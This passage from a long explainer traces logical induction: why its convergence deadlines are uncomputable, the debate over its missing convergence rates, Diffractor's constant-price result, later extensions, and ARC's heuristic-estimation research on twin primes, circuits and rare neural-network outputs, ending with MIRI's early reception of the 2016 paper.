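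You could use this program to find out whether A is a theorem by running two searches side by side. One goes through every possible proof and stops if it reaches a proof of A. The other computes the logical inductor's prices day by day, checks them against the deadlines for smaller and smaller margins, and stops if A's price is still outside a margin after that margin's deadline.

If A is a theorem, the proof search eventually stops, and the price search never does, because the deadlines are reliable. If A isn't a theorem, the proof search runs forever, but the price of A settles below $1, since a logical inductor gives a limiting probability of 1 only to theorems. If it settles at 70 cents, for example, the price may stay above 75 cents long after day 1,000,000, but it eventually falls below 75 cents and the price search stops. Exactly one of the two searches stops, so you learn whether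 A is a theorem by seeing which one does.

No program can do this for every sentence of Peano arithmetic, or of any other consistent theory that can describe computations, so the program that sets deadlines cannot exist. If the axioms prove only truths about the whole numbers, such a program would also solve Turing's halting problem, because A could be the statement that a given program stops.

The argument rules out a single method for working out a deadline for every sentence, though someone might still work out a deadline for a particular one. A faster computer would get through the days sooner but wouldn't make the number of days computable. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the computing time a logical inductor spends on each day and the number of days its prices take to settle, but they leave this as an open problem. They don't give a running time for their algorithm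 because it depends on the orders in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices, which the paper doesn't specify.

### The dispute over the missing rates

Rob, who blogs as nostalgebraist, accepted the proofs but argued that the criterion is too weak to identify good reasoners. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning and had used similar betting arguments to build a forecasting method, defended the result in a long online exchange. Several others who knew the theory joined in.

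Rob's starting point was that the definition of exploitation ignores speed. It depends only on whether a trader can win without limit, so a market that corrects a mistake after ten days and one that corrects it after 10¹⁰⁰ days both pass. A theorem in Garrabrant and colleagues' own paper supports this complaint. If you change a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days, the result is still a logical inductor. You could replace the prices for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days with arbitrary numbers between zero and $1, so the criterion alone doesn't constrain any price that anybody will ever see.

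The guarantees also hold for one trader at a time. Each trader enforces some pattern, for instance that A and "not not A" have the same price, and for each pattern there is a day from which the prices respect it to within a cent. There may be no day from which they respect every pattern, because there are infinitely many patterns and these days can be arbitrarily late. The paper's construction adds one trader a day, so by any given day only finitely many traders have had any influence. Convergence with a separate deadline for each pattern is called pointwise. Rob wanted something closer to uniform convergence, where one deadline covers every pattern.

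Rob then imagined changing the algorithm so that it stops adding traders after number 3↑↑↑3, the tower of 7.6 trillion threes from the Benford test. The theorems would no longer apply, because they depend on the algorithm eventually reaching every efficient trader. But the prices would be the same as before on every day up to day 3↑↑↑3, so nobody could observe a difference in practice. If the early prices were any good, it would have to be because of how the algorithm combines the traders it has already reached, which the theorems don't address.

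Rob also compared two ways of finding the point where a function equals zero, such as √2 (about 1.4142136) for x² − 2. Newton's method starts from a guess and follows the slope of the curve to a better one. From 1 it moves to 1.5, then to about 1.4167, then to about 1.414216. The other method lists all fractions in an arbitrary order, tries them one at a time and keeps the best so far. This also gets as close to √2 as you like, since the list contains fractions that close. Both methods provably converge, so proving convergence doesn't help in choosing between them. Rob thought that an algorithm which works through all traders in an arbitrary order was uncomfortably like the list of fractions.

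Kosoy replied that this kind of criticism would condemn half of theoretical computer science, since complexity theory and statistical learning theory are full of asymptotic results. A classic paper by Blackwell and Dubins, on how Bayesian reasoners with different starting beliefs come to agree, gives no convergence rates either. Kosoy read the 2016 theorem as an existence proof that a reasoner can meet certain long-run standards. Even if those standards are weak, proving that anything meets them was hard, whereas the list of fractions obviously works.

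Kosoy also thought it unreasonable to demand uniform convergence. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for the first million days, nobody can tell them apart before then, by Bayes' theorem or by human judgement. A Bayesian who gives the right hypothesis a prior probability of one in a trillion will usually take longer to find it than one who gives it one in ten.

Another participant explained why there is no day after which every trader's gains are small. If exactly one of 1,000 claims is true and nothing tells them apart, a sensible reasoner prices each at about a tenth of a cent. Some trader happens to have the true claim written into its program, and it multiplies its money by 1,000. Larger sets of this kind keep turning up, so some trader can always make a large gain later. Rob accepted the argument but said that if only something weak can be proved in the framework, and the obvious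 stronger result cannot, perhaps it is the wrong framework.

### Counting mistakes instead of days

Kosoy's most substantial reply was that one can put a limit on how much each trader wins, even if one can't say when it will win. Garrabrant and colleagues don't state such a limit for their algorithm, but it follows from the lemmas they use to build the trading firm. Since the whole firm gains at most $1 and its other members can lose at most $2 between them, a trader's winnings multiplied by its weight in the firm can never exceed $3.

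The trader who buys theorems one at a time for less than 95 cents earns at least 5 cents a round. If it is tenth on the list and has a budget of $1, its weight is 2⁻¹¹, or 1 in 2,048. It can then win at most $6,144 (3 × 2,048), so it can complete at most 122,880 rounds. The limit is about 126 million rounds if it is twentieth, and about 1.5 × 10³² if it is hundredth.

This is consistent with the proof that deadlines are uncomputable, because a round lasts until the theorem's proof arrives, which could take any length of time. While the trader waits, the market can misprice other theorems on the same list without losing anything to the trader. The limit is also of little use for traders far down the list of traders, so its usefulness depends heavily on their order.

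Kosoy suggested ordering traders by the length of their programs, so that those enforcing simple patterns come early. Rob was interested in what this would achieve, but thought that the ordering would then deserve the credit rather than the criterion. Rob's example was structural risk minimisation, a statistical method that chooses among increasingly flexible families of models, such as polynomials of degree one, two and so on. Its long-run guarantee would hold even if the families were in a different order, but with limited data it matters a lot that the simple ones come first. Kosoy answered that this order is an assumption too. It works because most functions people meet in practice are smooth enough for a low-degree polynomial to fit them well.

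They also disagreed about what would be left of the paper's guarantees if the list of traders stopped at some large number. Kosoy pointed out that a single trader is enough to push the prices of one list of theorems above 95 cents, so that guarantee survives if the trader comes before the cut-off. Rob replied that only finitely many of the paper's infinitely many guarantees would survive, and that one would have to do more mathematics to find out which.

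Another participant thought that Kosoy's comparison with other asymptotic results was too generous. If a theorist finds an algorithm whose running time grows as n¹², programmers can reasonably hope for a faster one. Logical induction has no computable bound to improve on. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence, a day after which its price stays within 25 cents of its final value. After that day, a theorem's price would be at least 75 cents and a refutable sentence's at most 25. The sentences priced above 50 cents would then form a computable set containing every theorem and no refutable sentence, and logicians have proved that no such set exists. So even if you waited Ack(n, n) days for each sentence n symbols long, where Ack is the Ackermann function, some prices would still be more than 25 cents from their final values.

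On this view, an efficient approximation to logical induction might compute each day's prices quickly but still take far too many days to converge. The participant compared it to a procedure that answers a yes-or-no question correctly very slightly more than half the time. Running it repeatedly and taking the majority answer makes it more reliable, but if its advantage over guessing is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, this takes something like 2²⁰⁰ runs. The participant granted that some of the paper's theorems concern prices that are useful long before they settle, as when a logical inductor predicts theorems ahead of their proofs. But those theorems also describe what happens eventually, without specifying when. Kosoy responded by focusing less on formal logic than on using the theory to forecast observations, where Rob thought slow convergence mattered at least as much.

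The two sides moved closer together. Kosoy agreed that the criterion alone is, in a relevant sense, too weak, but saw it as a necessary first step and expected the construction to have stronger properties than the theorem shows. Rob thought it quite possible that the method of combining traders would lead to good practical algorithms, but said the theorem made this neither more nor less likely. The participant who gave the example of the 1,000 claims thought the guarantees were about as strong as anyone could ask for, but doubted that a practical algorithm would look much like a logical inductor, because the fixed-point prices are so hard to find.

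Kosoy's limit on winnings answers part of Rob's complaint, since it holds at every finite time. But it is a property of one algorithm with a particular list of traders. It doesn't follow from the criterion, which allows any prices for any finite time, provided they eventually improve. So knowing that a system is a logical inductor isn't, by itself, a reason to trust its current prices.

### Perfect prices that a trader can exploit

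In 2018, a researcher who posts as Diffractor proved in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* that a trader can exploit any market whose prices never change, however good those prices are.

Suppose the axioms imply nothing about an endless string of zeros and ones. For each m, 2ᵐ sentences describe the possible first m bits, and exactly one of them is true. The trader works through all the sentences in order. Each day it sells whatever it holds and spends $1 on the next sentence. Since prices never change, it gets its dollar back when it sells, so it is never down by more than $1.

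The prices in each group have to add up to $1, because otherwise another trader could profit from the discrepancy. At least one of the 1,024 sentences about the first ten bits must therefore cost no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar. When the trader reaches that sentence, its dollar buys shares that are worth at least $1,024 if the sentence is true. With twenty bits, the shares could be worth more than $1 million. The trader can lose at most $1 and its possible winnings have no upper limit, so it exploits the market. A single world can provide all of these wins. If each successive bit of the string is the cheaper of the two options, the price at least halves at every step, and the trader's net worth in that world reaches ever higher peaks.

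Diffractor built the string from arithmetical claims about consistency. A reply to the post pointed out that some of these claims imply others, so not every string is possible, and suggested using sentences that refer to themselves instead.

A logical inductor's prices converge to a fixed and coherent set of values. Diffractor's result is that a trader could exploit a reasoner that published those values from the first day, which is odd because no efficient trader can exploit the inductor that slowly approaches them. No program can compute the limiting values, so they already fail the paper's definition of a logical inductor, but they would fail even if the definition didn't require computability. The trader's strategy relies on selling its shares for what it paid, which it can't count on when prices move.

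Diffractor concluded that the criterion is too strong, since it excludes some price histories that look ideal over an infinite period and seems to restrict the route prices take to their limit instead of where they end up. Rob had called it too weak because it allows any behaviour over a finite period. The two complaints are compatible because they concern different time spans.

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* suggests two ways to relax the definition of exploitation. One is to count a trader's unlimited winnings only if the worlds in which it makes them together have positive probability. Diffractor's trader would then not count, because it gets rich on only one string, which has probability zero. If the constant prices are a logical inductor's limiting values, no program can print that string either, because the probabilities those values give to longer and longer prefixes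 of a printable string don't approach zero. It may be unreasonable to require that prices guard against a trader who gets rich only in a world that nobody can describe.

The other suggestion is to require the trader's net worth to grow towards infinity and stay high. Diffractor's trader would not meet this requirement, because it is down by $1 most of the time, with occasional peaks. A commenter on the post sketched a trader that would defeat this version too. It buys at least one share each of A, "A and B", "A and B and C" and so on, choosing the sentences so that the first purchase costs at most 50 cents and the limit halves with each later purchase, which keeps total spending to at most $1. If all the sentences are true, every share is worth $1 and the trader's wealth grows forever. When a combination turns out to cost too much, the trader sells it, gets its money back and tries a different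 sentence. The commenter did not work out how to make these trades continuous, as the rules require, but described this as routine.

In 2021, someone asked whether Diffractor's result undermined the criterion. Abram Demski, who had proposed one of the early algorithms for logical uncertainty, found the result puzzling but far from damning. He guessed that it bothers people because they expect a reasoner's beliefs to move towards a state of greatest knowledge. A logical inductor meets that expectation in another way, by coming to trust its future prices more than its present ones.

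Demski also described unpublished work on a weaker criterion that constant prices can satisfy, and credited Sam Eisenstat with most of the proof. For a single deductive process, which supplies the theorems, a method can meet the weaker criterion without meeting the original. But as Demski remembered the result, the methods that meet the weaker criterion for every deductive process are exactly those that meet the original for every deductive process, though the theorem may need further technical assumptions.

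Constant prices can't suit every deductive process, because one process may prove a sentence that another refutes. They can suit a particular process only if someone has built in its answers beforehand, which Demski called foreknowledge rather than induction. Demski thought the 2016 paper should have concentrated on the universal version, which the paper's algorithm already satisfies.

If Demski remembered the theorem correctly, Diffractor's result matters much less, because relaxing the criterion would not admit any new general method of reasoning. But when asked later, Demski said the proof had not yet appeared in writing.

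### Where the computation goes

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal". The algorithm has to check each list of prices it tries against every way of marking the traded sentences true or false, and 100 sentences can be marked in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. They say they chose their definitions to make the theory clear, not to make the algorithm fast.

The algorithm also cannot focus on a chosen question such as Goldbach's conjecture, because it assigns probabilities to whatever sentences its traders mention. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast it with research on metareasoning, in which a program decides which calculation to do next while it is still reasoning. They also mention numerical methods that people can already use to assign probabilities to the answer to one specific problem, such as the value of an integral.

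They suggest that a separate program could direct the work. It would query a partly trained logical inductor for other statements likely to bear on Goldbach's conjecture and spend its computing time on those. Sometimes it might train the inductor further instead, if that were the best use of its time. The authors call these ideas purely speculative.

The theorem answers one of the three questions set out at the start, the existence question, by showing that a computable reasoner can meet the logical induction criterion. Rob and Diffractor disputed whether the criterion is a good standard, which the proof can't decide, but neither disputed the proof. The finite-resources question remains open, because the criterion allows any price on any particular day and the paper's algorithm is far too slow to use. The theorem doesn't decide the application question either, since that depends on what people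 do with the theory.

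## What later theory built on it or put in its place

Theorists continued to propose and test formal standards for reasoning about unproved claims after 2016. Some kept the logical induction criterion and studied what else follows from it, or changed what the bets are about. Researchers in the largest programme, at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, instead want to estimate a mathematical quantity from its definition, without waiting for a record of past successes to learn from.

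*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, identifies two gaps for later work to fill: logical induction gives no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded computation can achieve, and no usable estimate of how much computation a given task will take. Extensions of the criterion mostly addressed other questions.

### Extensions of the criterion

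Soon after the original paper, Garrabrant adapted the criterion to a simpler setting without axioms. A universal inductor assigns prices to claims about an infinite string of zeros and ones, and its prices each day form an ordinary probability distribution over such strings. Conditioning it on a set of axioms produces a logical inductor for those axioms.

In this setting, given any finite list of claims about the string, exactly one of which must be true, we can assign each claim a positive fraction so that the fractions add up to 1, and some universal inductor's prices will settle on exactly those fractions. The construction adds an extra trader to the trading firm, with a far larger budget than the rest, who buys a claim whenever its price is below the assigned fraction and sells whenever it is above. If a claim with a target of 30 cents settled at 20, this trader's winnings would grow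 without limit in the worlds where the claim is true, so the price has to go to 30.

The same method works for sentences that Peano arithmetic leaves open. One logical inductor can settle at 10 per cent on such a sentence and another at 90 per cent. Even with unlimited time, the logical induction criterion rules out certainty about a single open sentence but does little else to fix its probability. The criterion is stricter about infinite strings. A universal inductor gives a particular infinite string a positive final probability only if some program can guess the string bit by bit, revising each guess only finitely often.

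Logical inductors come to trust the prices they will set on any later day that a program can name. In *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, Garrabrant (2016) asked whether an inductor could also trust the prices it will eventually settle on. The first obstacle is that the proof that prices settle assumes consistent axioms, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Adding a clause that sets every price to zero forever if a contradiction turns up would let the axioms prove that prices settle in either case. But the inductor is never certain that the axioms are consistent. If its probability for their consistency settles at 90 per cent, it will price "1 + 1 = 2" at almost $1 while expecting the final price to be about 90 cents. A commenter proposed a different clause, under which the deductive process would recover from a contradiction by adding compatible sentences one at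 a time, but then found a false step in the proof and suspected the construction was broken.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), on the limits of computable rules for inductive reasoning, describes a construction that goes through the sentences of arithmetic in order and accepts each one that is consistent with the axioms and the sentences already accepted. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and all others get 0. These values satisfy the laws of probability, and a program can approximate them by treating each sentence as consistent until it finds a contradiction. But they are useless as a guide to belief because they leave no uncertainty about any unsettled sentence, and the approximations, as with Demski's 2012 algorithm, need not reflect any proof before it is found.

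Vanessa Kosoy applied similar betting arguments to observations in *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017). Bayesian forecasting works well if one of the forecaster's hypotheses is exactly right, but a hypothesis may capture only part of the truth. For example, it might specify only that every second bit in a sequence repeats the one before it. Kosoy treats such an incomplete model as the set of all probability distributions that fit it. She proves that for any list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions come to fit every model on the list that the true source of the bits satisfies. This convergence is weaker than the kind Bayesian forecasters get when one of their hypotheses is exactly right.

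Betting on a claim that may never be settled raises a separate difficulty. If a real prediction market pays out on the twin prime conjecture only when someone proves it, the price measures the chance of a proof, not the chance that the conjecture is true. In *Betting on What Is Neither Verifiable nor Falsifiable*, Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir and Long Tran-Thanh (2024) suggested betting on a game instead. A doubter names a number, and a believer wins by producing a pair of twin primes above it, which simple arithmetic can check. They offer this as an alternative to logical induction and relate it to constructivism, the view that showing a mathematical object exists requires being able to construct it. However, a believer who fails to find a pair loses even if one exists.

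None of these results covers how an agent should act. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, added decision-making by replacing traders with hypotheses that recommend actions and promise rewards. Their agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that keep promises of high reward. For example, an agent might choose each day between a sure 50 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if some distant, unpredictable digit of pi is below 6. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 60 cents. The tickets pay 60 cents on average, so the agent must learn to choose them. It can ignore a hypothesis that promises 80 cents from the same tickets, except for occasional further tests.

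The theory also covers agents who face predictions of their own behaviour, as players in a game do. Assuming that such agents are logically omniscient leads to contradictions, much as it does for a sentence about its own price. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, which describes the strategies that several of these agents can settle into when they play one another. The standard of testing a hypothesis infinitely often allows any delay between tests, so it has the same weakness over finite periods as logical induction.

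*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate. FairBot either finds a proof within its budget or doesn't, and the survey presents logical induction as one answer to what an agent should believe before it has a proof.

### Assuming independence until a reason appears

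*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) began ARC's programme with a rule that number theorists habitually use. When they have estimates for the chances of A and of B, and know nothing about how the two are related, they multiply the estimates to get the chance of both. If they later notice a connection, they correct the result. Terence Tao had stated essentially this rule in 2012, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted to formalize it mathematically.

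Their main example is the number of twin primes, which one can work out for pairs below 1,000,000. By the logarithm rule for primes, a number in that range has about a 1 in 13.8 chance of being prime. Calculating the chance that x and x + 2 are both prime is extremely hard, so presume that the two are independent. The chance is then about 1 in 191, which gives 5,239 pairs. The corrections come next:

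| Consideration | Factor | Estimated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | | 5,239 |
| If x is odd, so is x + 2 | × 2 | 10,478 |
| Divisibility by 3 | × 3/4 | 7,859 |
| Divisibility by 5 | × 15/16 | 7,368 |
| Divisibility by 7 | × 35/36 | 7,163 |
| Divisibility by larger primes | × 0.966 | 6,917 |
| Smaller numbers are more often prime | × 1.192 | 8,248 |

For example, if divisibility by 3 were independent for x and x + 2, the chance that 3 divides neither would be 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. The actual chance is 1/3, because x must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the correction factor for 3 is 3/4. Together, the divisibility corrections raise the first estimate by about 30 per cent. The final estimate, made without counting any pairs, is about 1 per cent above the true count of 8,169.

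The estimated number of pairs grows without limit as the bound rises. If we presume independence again, this time between one pair and the next, the twin prime conjecture gets a probability of 1. Christiano and colleagues point out that this probability accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that someone will notice a new connection. For pairs of the form x and x + 1, the same first step gives an estimate of 5,239 pairs below a million, and the same reasoning gives infinitely many pairs with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

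Fermat's last theorem gives a less obvious failure. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. For n = 4, the presumption of independence gives a 2.8 per cent chance that a solution exists, and successive corrections move it to 2.3, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.2 per cent. For n = 3, it predicts infinitely many solutions, with about three among values up to a million. There are none, which would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time. The reason is a formula that converts any solution into a larger one. Analysis shows that every large solution arises from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the estimated chance of a solution drops from 1 to 0.

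The method did better on Leonhard Euler's 1769 conjecture that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions either. Presuming independence predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly, and Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988. The smallest solution has d = 422,481. Christiano and colleagues took a random sample of Wikipedia's unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75 per cent. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because nobody has yet defined what counts as a valid argument.

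### What a formal version would have to do

To supply that definition, they compare two kinds of program. A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and answers true, false or don't know. A heuristic estimator takes a quantity and any set of arguments about it, and always returns a best guess. They list six properties that it should have:

- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
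- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- If someone gives it a proof that a quantity is at least zero, its estimate is at least zero.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Neither does repeating or reordering the arguments.
- Without any reason to think that two quantities are related, it estimates their product by multiplying its estimates.

They knew of no estimator with all six. One simple candidate estimates a quantity as the midpoint between its best proven lower and upper bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions too complicated for anyone to prove more about them. Exactly one of the four combinations (both 1, only A, only B, neither) holds, so their estimates should add up to 1, but the midpoint rule gives each of them one half, for a total of 2.

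The list doesn't include improving with every argument, because even an ideal reasoner can't do that. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the valid proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who chooses which true arguments to present can therefore usually mislead the estimator, which matters if the arguments come from someone with a stake in the answer.

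Christiano and colleagues proposed starting with boolean circuits, which are fixed sequences of operations such as "and" and "or" on bits, and estimating how often a circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. In their small example with three input bits, treating the inputs to each operation as independent gives about 47 per cent (30/64). The true figure is 25 per cent, and the estimate is wrong because two of the operations share an input. An estimator can track such correlations, but the best general method they had often produced probabilities below 0 or above 1. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman's doctoral thesis, continued the work on circuits, concentrating on sums and on respect for proofs.

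*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it predicts that its estimates for some kind of quantity are 5 too low on average, it should already have raised them by 5. A logical inductor meets a comparable standard in the long run because it trusts its own future prices.

### Reasons and track records

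A heuristic estimator should accept the twin prime argument the first time it is given it. Christiano and colleagues write that a logical inductor would not change its probability for the conjecture when given the argument, though it would eventually learn to rely on such arguments after they had predicted well. In the 2016 construction, one trader on the list would bet using the formula behind the table. If that trader came twentieth and had a budget of $1, its weight in the trading firm would be about 1 in 2 million, and it would have to win many bets on counts of primes before it moved prices much.

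The estimator can also immediately assign probability 1 to the twin prime conjecture, then lower it if someone finds a new connection. A logical inductor's probability can converge to 1 only for a theorem. Christiano and colleagues ask whether avoiding certainty in this way is a basic principle of good reasoning or only a precaution against reasons one has overlooked.

Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from 2026, illustrates the difference between learning from cases and reasoning from structure. Suppose you want to estimate what fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) have an even number of prime factors, and you find that 530 of 1,000 chosen at random do. If you learn from cases, you treat the sample as representative and estimate 53 per cent. If you reason from structure, you start by presuming that each number has a 50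 per cent chance and that the numbers are unrelated. The results then change only 1,000 of the 1.07 billion terms in the estimate, which moves from 50 per cent to 50.000003. The true fraction is very close to a half, so the second method does much better here. Had the presumption been wrong, the second method would have missed a bias that a large enough sample would reveal. According to the account, the lack of correlation between the numbers would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

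A sensible reasoner needs both structural arguments and evidence from observed cases. Suppose people checked many primes beyond some point and found no more twin primes. The structural argument would still predict twins at the usual rate, but Christiano and colleagues agree that one should stop betting on them. They chose to work on structural arguments because researchers had done less to formalise them. They also accept that a neural network trained to judge mathematical statements might learn to be a good heuristic estimator. They would then want to understand what it had learned, which a description of the training process doesn't explain.

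### Whether there is always a reason to find

ARC's programme depends on whether there would have to be a reason if the twin primes ran out. An estimator that ignores track records can be reliable only if every striking pattern has an explanation that someone could give the estimator. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of pi were 3s, for example, he would expect an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof.

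The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from February 2025, states a version of this as a precise conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits, which scramble a string of bits in a way that can always be undone. A circuit on 30 bits has 1,048,576 inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles like a random shuffle, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should. The chance that none does is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits nevertheless have this property for a reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because it turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

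The conjecture is that there is a fast program for checking a written explanation against a circuit. For every circuit with the property, the program would accept some explanation of reasonable length (polynomial in the size of the circuit). For 99 per cent of random circuits, it would accept none. Replacing 99 with 100 would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. NP = coNP would mean roughly that whenever no input satisfies a circuit, there is a short proof of that fact.

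The one per cent allows explanations that are weaker than proofs. For example, a circuit might leave the first ten bits alone and scramble the other twenty. Only 1,024 different inputs to the scrambled part end in ten zeros, so the expected number of matches is about one, and the chance of none is about 37 per cent. When such a circuit has the property, the checking program has to accept this structure as an explanation, although most circuits that share it lack the property.

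It isn't clear what evidence could decide the conjecture. ARC's researchers think that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics probably cannot prove it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. Neyman reported that in experiments with small reversible circuits, those with the property had a structure that made it immediately obvious why. This supports the conjecture only mildly, because small circuits have little room for hidden structure. *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, a post from March 2025, proves that the conjecture and one further plausible assumption together imply arbitrarily stronger versions of the conjecture.

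Jacob Hilton, another ARC researcher, addressed the objection that some coincidences must happen by luck. If it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility that should occur 1 per cent of the time, there are about 1,000 such possibilities. Hilton would expect around 10 of them to occur for no reason, so only clearly more than that would need an explanation. ARC's researchers have said that if the conjecture turned out to be false, they might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in their sense, and change the direction of their research.

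### Rare outputs of neural networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants these methods for neural networks because testing can miss rare disasters. *Competing with sampling*, which ARC published in 2025, motivates a general goal with the example of a model that does something catastrophic once in 10¹⁸ uses. Nobody will see that happen in a test. But suppose one can show from the model's structure that the catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. About 3 million tests are then enough to estimate the three chances, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸.

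In a first attempt, Gabriel Wu and Hilton compared ways to estimate how often small language models produce a rare output. Searching for inputs that lead to the output worked better than extrapolating from the network's internal values, and both beat plain sampling. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes the team's later move to theory and simpler networks.

ARC now works towards what it calls the matching sampling principle. If you estimate a network's average output by running it on 10,000 random inputs, your typical error is about 1 per cent of the standard deviation of a single output. The principle holds that for every network design, some method can match this accuracy in the same computing time by reasoning from the network's weights and a short explanation of their structure. Because the explanation could simply contain the answer, the method must also handle randomly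 chosen questions about the network. Finally, the method must be "mechanistic", meaning that it never assumes unseen cases resemble the ones it has seen, but ARC has no exact definition of this condition.

By late 2025 they had methods that matched sampling for several problems involving random objects, such as finding the share of directions that lie on the correct side of every plane in a random set. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, then proved a stronger result for simple neural networks with random weights. Their method describes the values in each layer by their averages, variances, correlations and higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a bell curve. It starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates these statistics one layer at a time. Leaving out the higher-order cumulants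 amounts to presuming that the values have no more complicated relationship.

For a network with n units in each layer, reaching a mean squared error of ε² takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and a fairly high target accuracy. Experiments used 256 units per layer and a more common activation function. For the same computation, the best versions were around 1,000 times more accurate than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more accurate with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

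Wu and colleagues also tested their method on rare events by estimating the chance that a value inside the network exceeds a high threshold. With enough computation for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero when the chance is below 1 in 5,695. Their method's typical error stayed under 30 per cent for events as rare as about 1 in 570,000, and it beat every alternative they tried until the chance was close to 1 in 57 million.

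For this narrow class of problems, Wu and colleagues have answered the finite-resources question in a way that logical induction never did, with an estimate, a bound on its average error and a running time. The guarantees cover only networks with random weights, which excludes the networks people use, because training makes weights far from random. Using the estimates to train a small network to imitate another worked slightly less well than ordinary training. The team measured running time in arithmetic operations rather than seconds, and in their current code minor steps take up most of the actual time. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on the algorithms.

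To apply the estimator to a trained network, ARC needs a way to find the network's structure and describe it to the estimator. According to the 2026 account, ARC does not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". Cryptography adds another obstacle. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing more than running it would. If a network's structure could be hidden in its weights this way, no efficient analysis of the finished network would be guaranteed to find it. ARC therefore plans to monitor the network throughout training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

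## The record of how the result was received and used

Later theorists extended logical induction or looked for a replacement, but their theorems don't show how many people thought the 2016 result was important or how they used it. Reviews, grants, publications and research plans give some idea, though a review records one reader's opinion, a grant also reflects what the funder thinks of the organisation, and people may abandon a plan. The documents that most directly discuss logical induction date from 2016 and 2017.

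### First reactions

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director and one of the paper's five authors, wrote the announcement that MIRI published on 12 September 2016. He saw a good chance that the framework would open up questions in decision theory and game theory that had long seemed intractable, and he was "cautiously optimistic" that it would help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

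One hoped-for use of logical induction was in systems that learn what people want by watching what they do. Researchers usually model the person as a Bayesian reasoner pursuing a goal. If the person makes a losing move at chess, a system with this model may conclude that the person wanted to lose. Treating the person as a logical inductor would allow for someone who wants to win and knows the rules, but hasn't worked out where the move leads.

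A month later, MIRI (2016) took questions from the public on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing as much good as they can. Soares had earlier named five big open problems for MIRI to work on:

- reasoning well, given enough time, about unproved claims
- identifying the best available decision, given a model of the world and a goal
- learning about an environment from inside it
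- working out what a system's goals refer to in a realistic model of the world
- reasoning about the behaviour of smarter reasoners

Soares had said that serious progress on any of them within five years would be thrilling, and he now counted logical induction as serious progress on two, maybe three.

In another answer, Soares said that logical induction "isn't that big a result". Soares said it answered some old philosophical questions but wasn't a tool for aligning AI systems and wasn't terribly useful in isolation. Its main effect was to raise Soares's confidence in MIRI's methods; five years without a result of this calibre would have lowered that confidence. MIRI was fundraising at the time, so this modest answer is probably more informative than the other one.

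A MIRI researcher also forecast how machine learning researchers who find AIXI useful would receive the paper. AIXI is an uncomputable ideal of an intelligent agent, built on Solomonoff's predictor. The researcher gave a 70 per cent chance that at least 40 per cent of these people, after spending a couple of hours on the paper, would think it at least a third as interesting or useful as AIXI. People with no interest in Solomonoff's theory probably wouldn't find logical induction compelling either. So MIRI expected to reach mainly the more theoretical part of the field.

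Outside MIRI, the *Bayesian Investor Blog* called the result "potentially important" two days after the paper came out, and warned that non-mathematicians would find the paper difficult. MIRI's October newsletter lists a discussion on *Shtetl-Optimized*, the blog of the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson. During the question session, Rob Bensinger of MIRI reported that Aaronson considered the paper important and theoretically interesting. Bensinger's account is second-hand, but he gave it in a list that also included unfavourable opinions of MIRI's work.

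### The discussion among mathematicians

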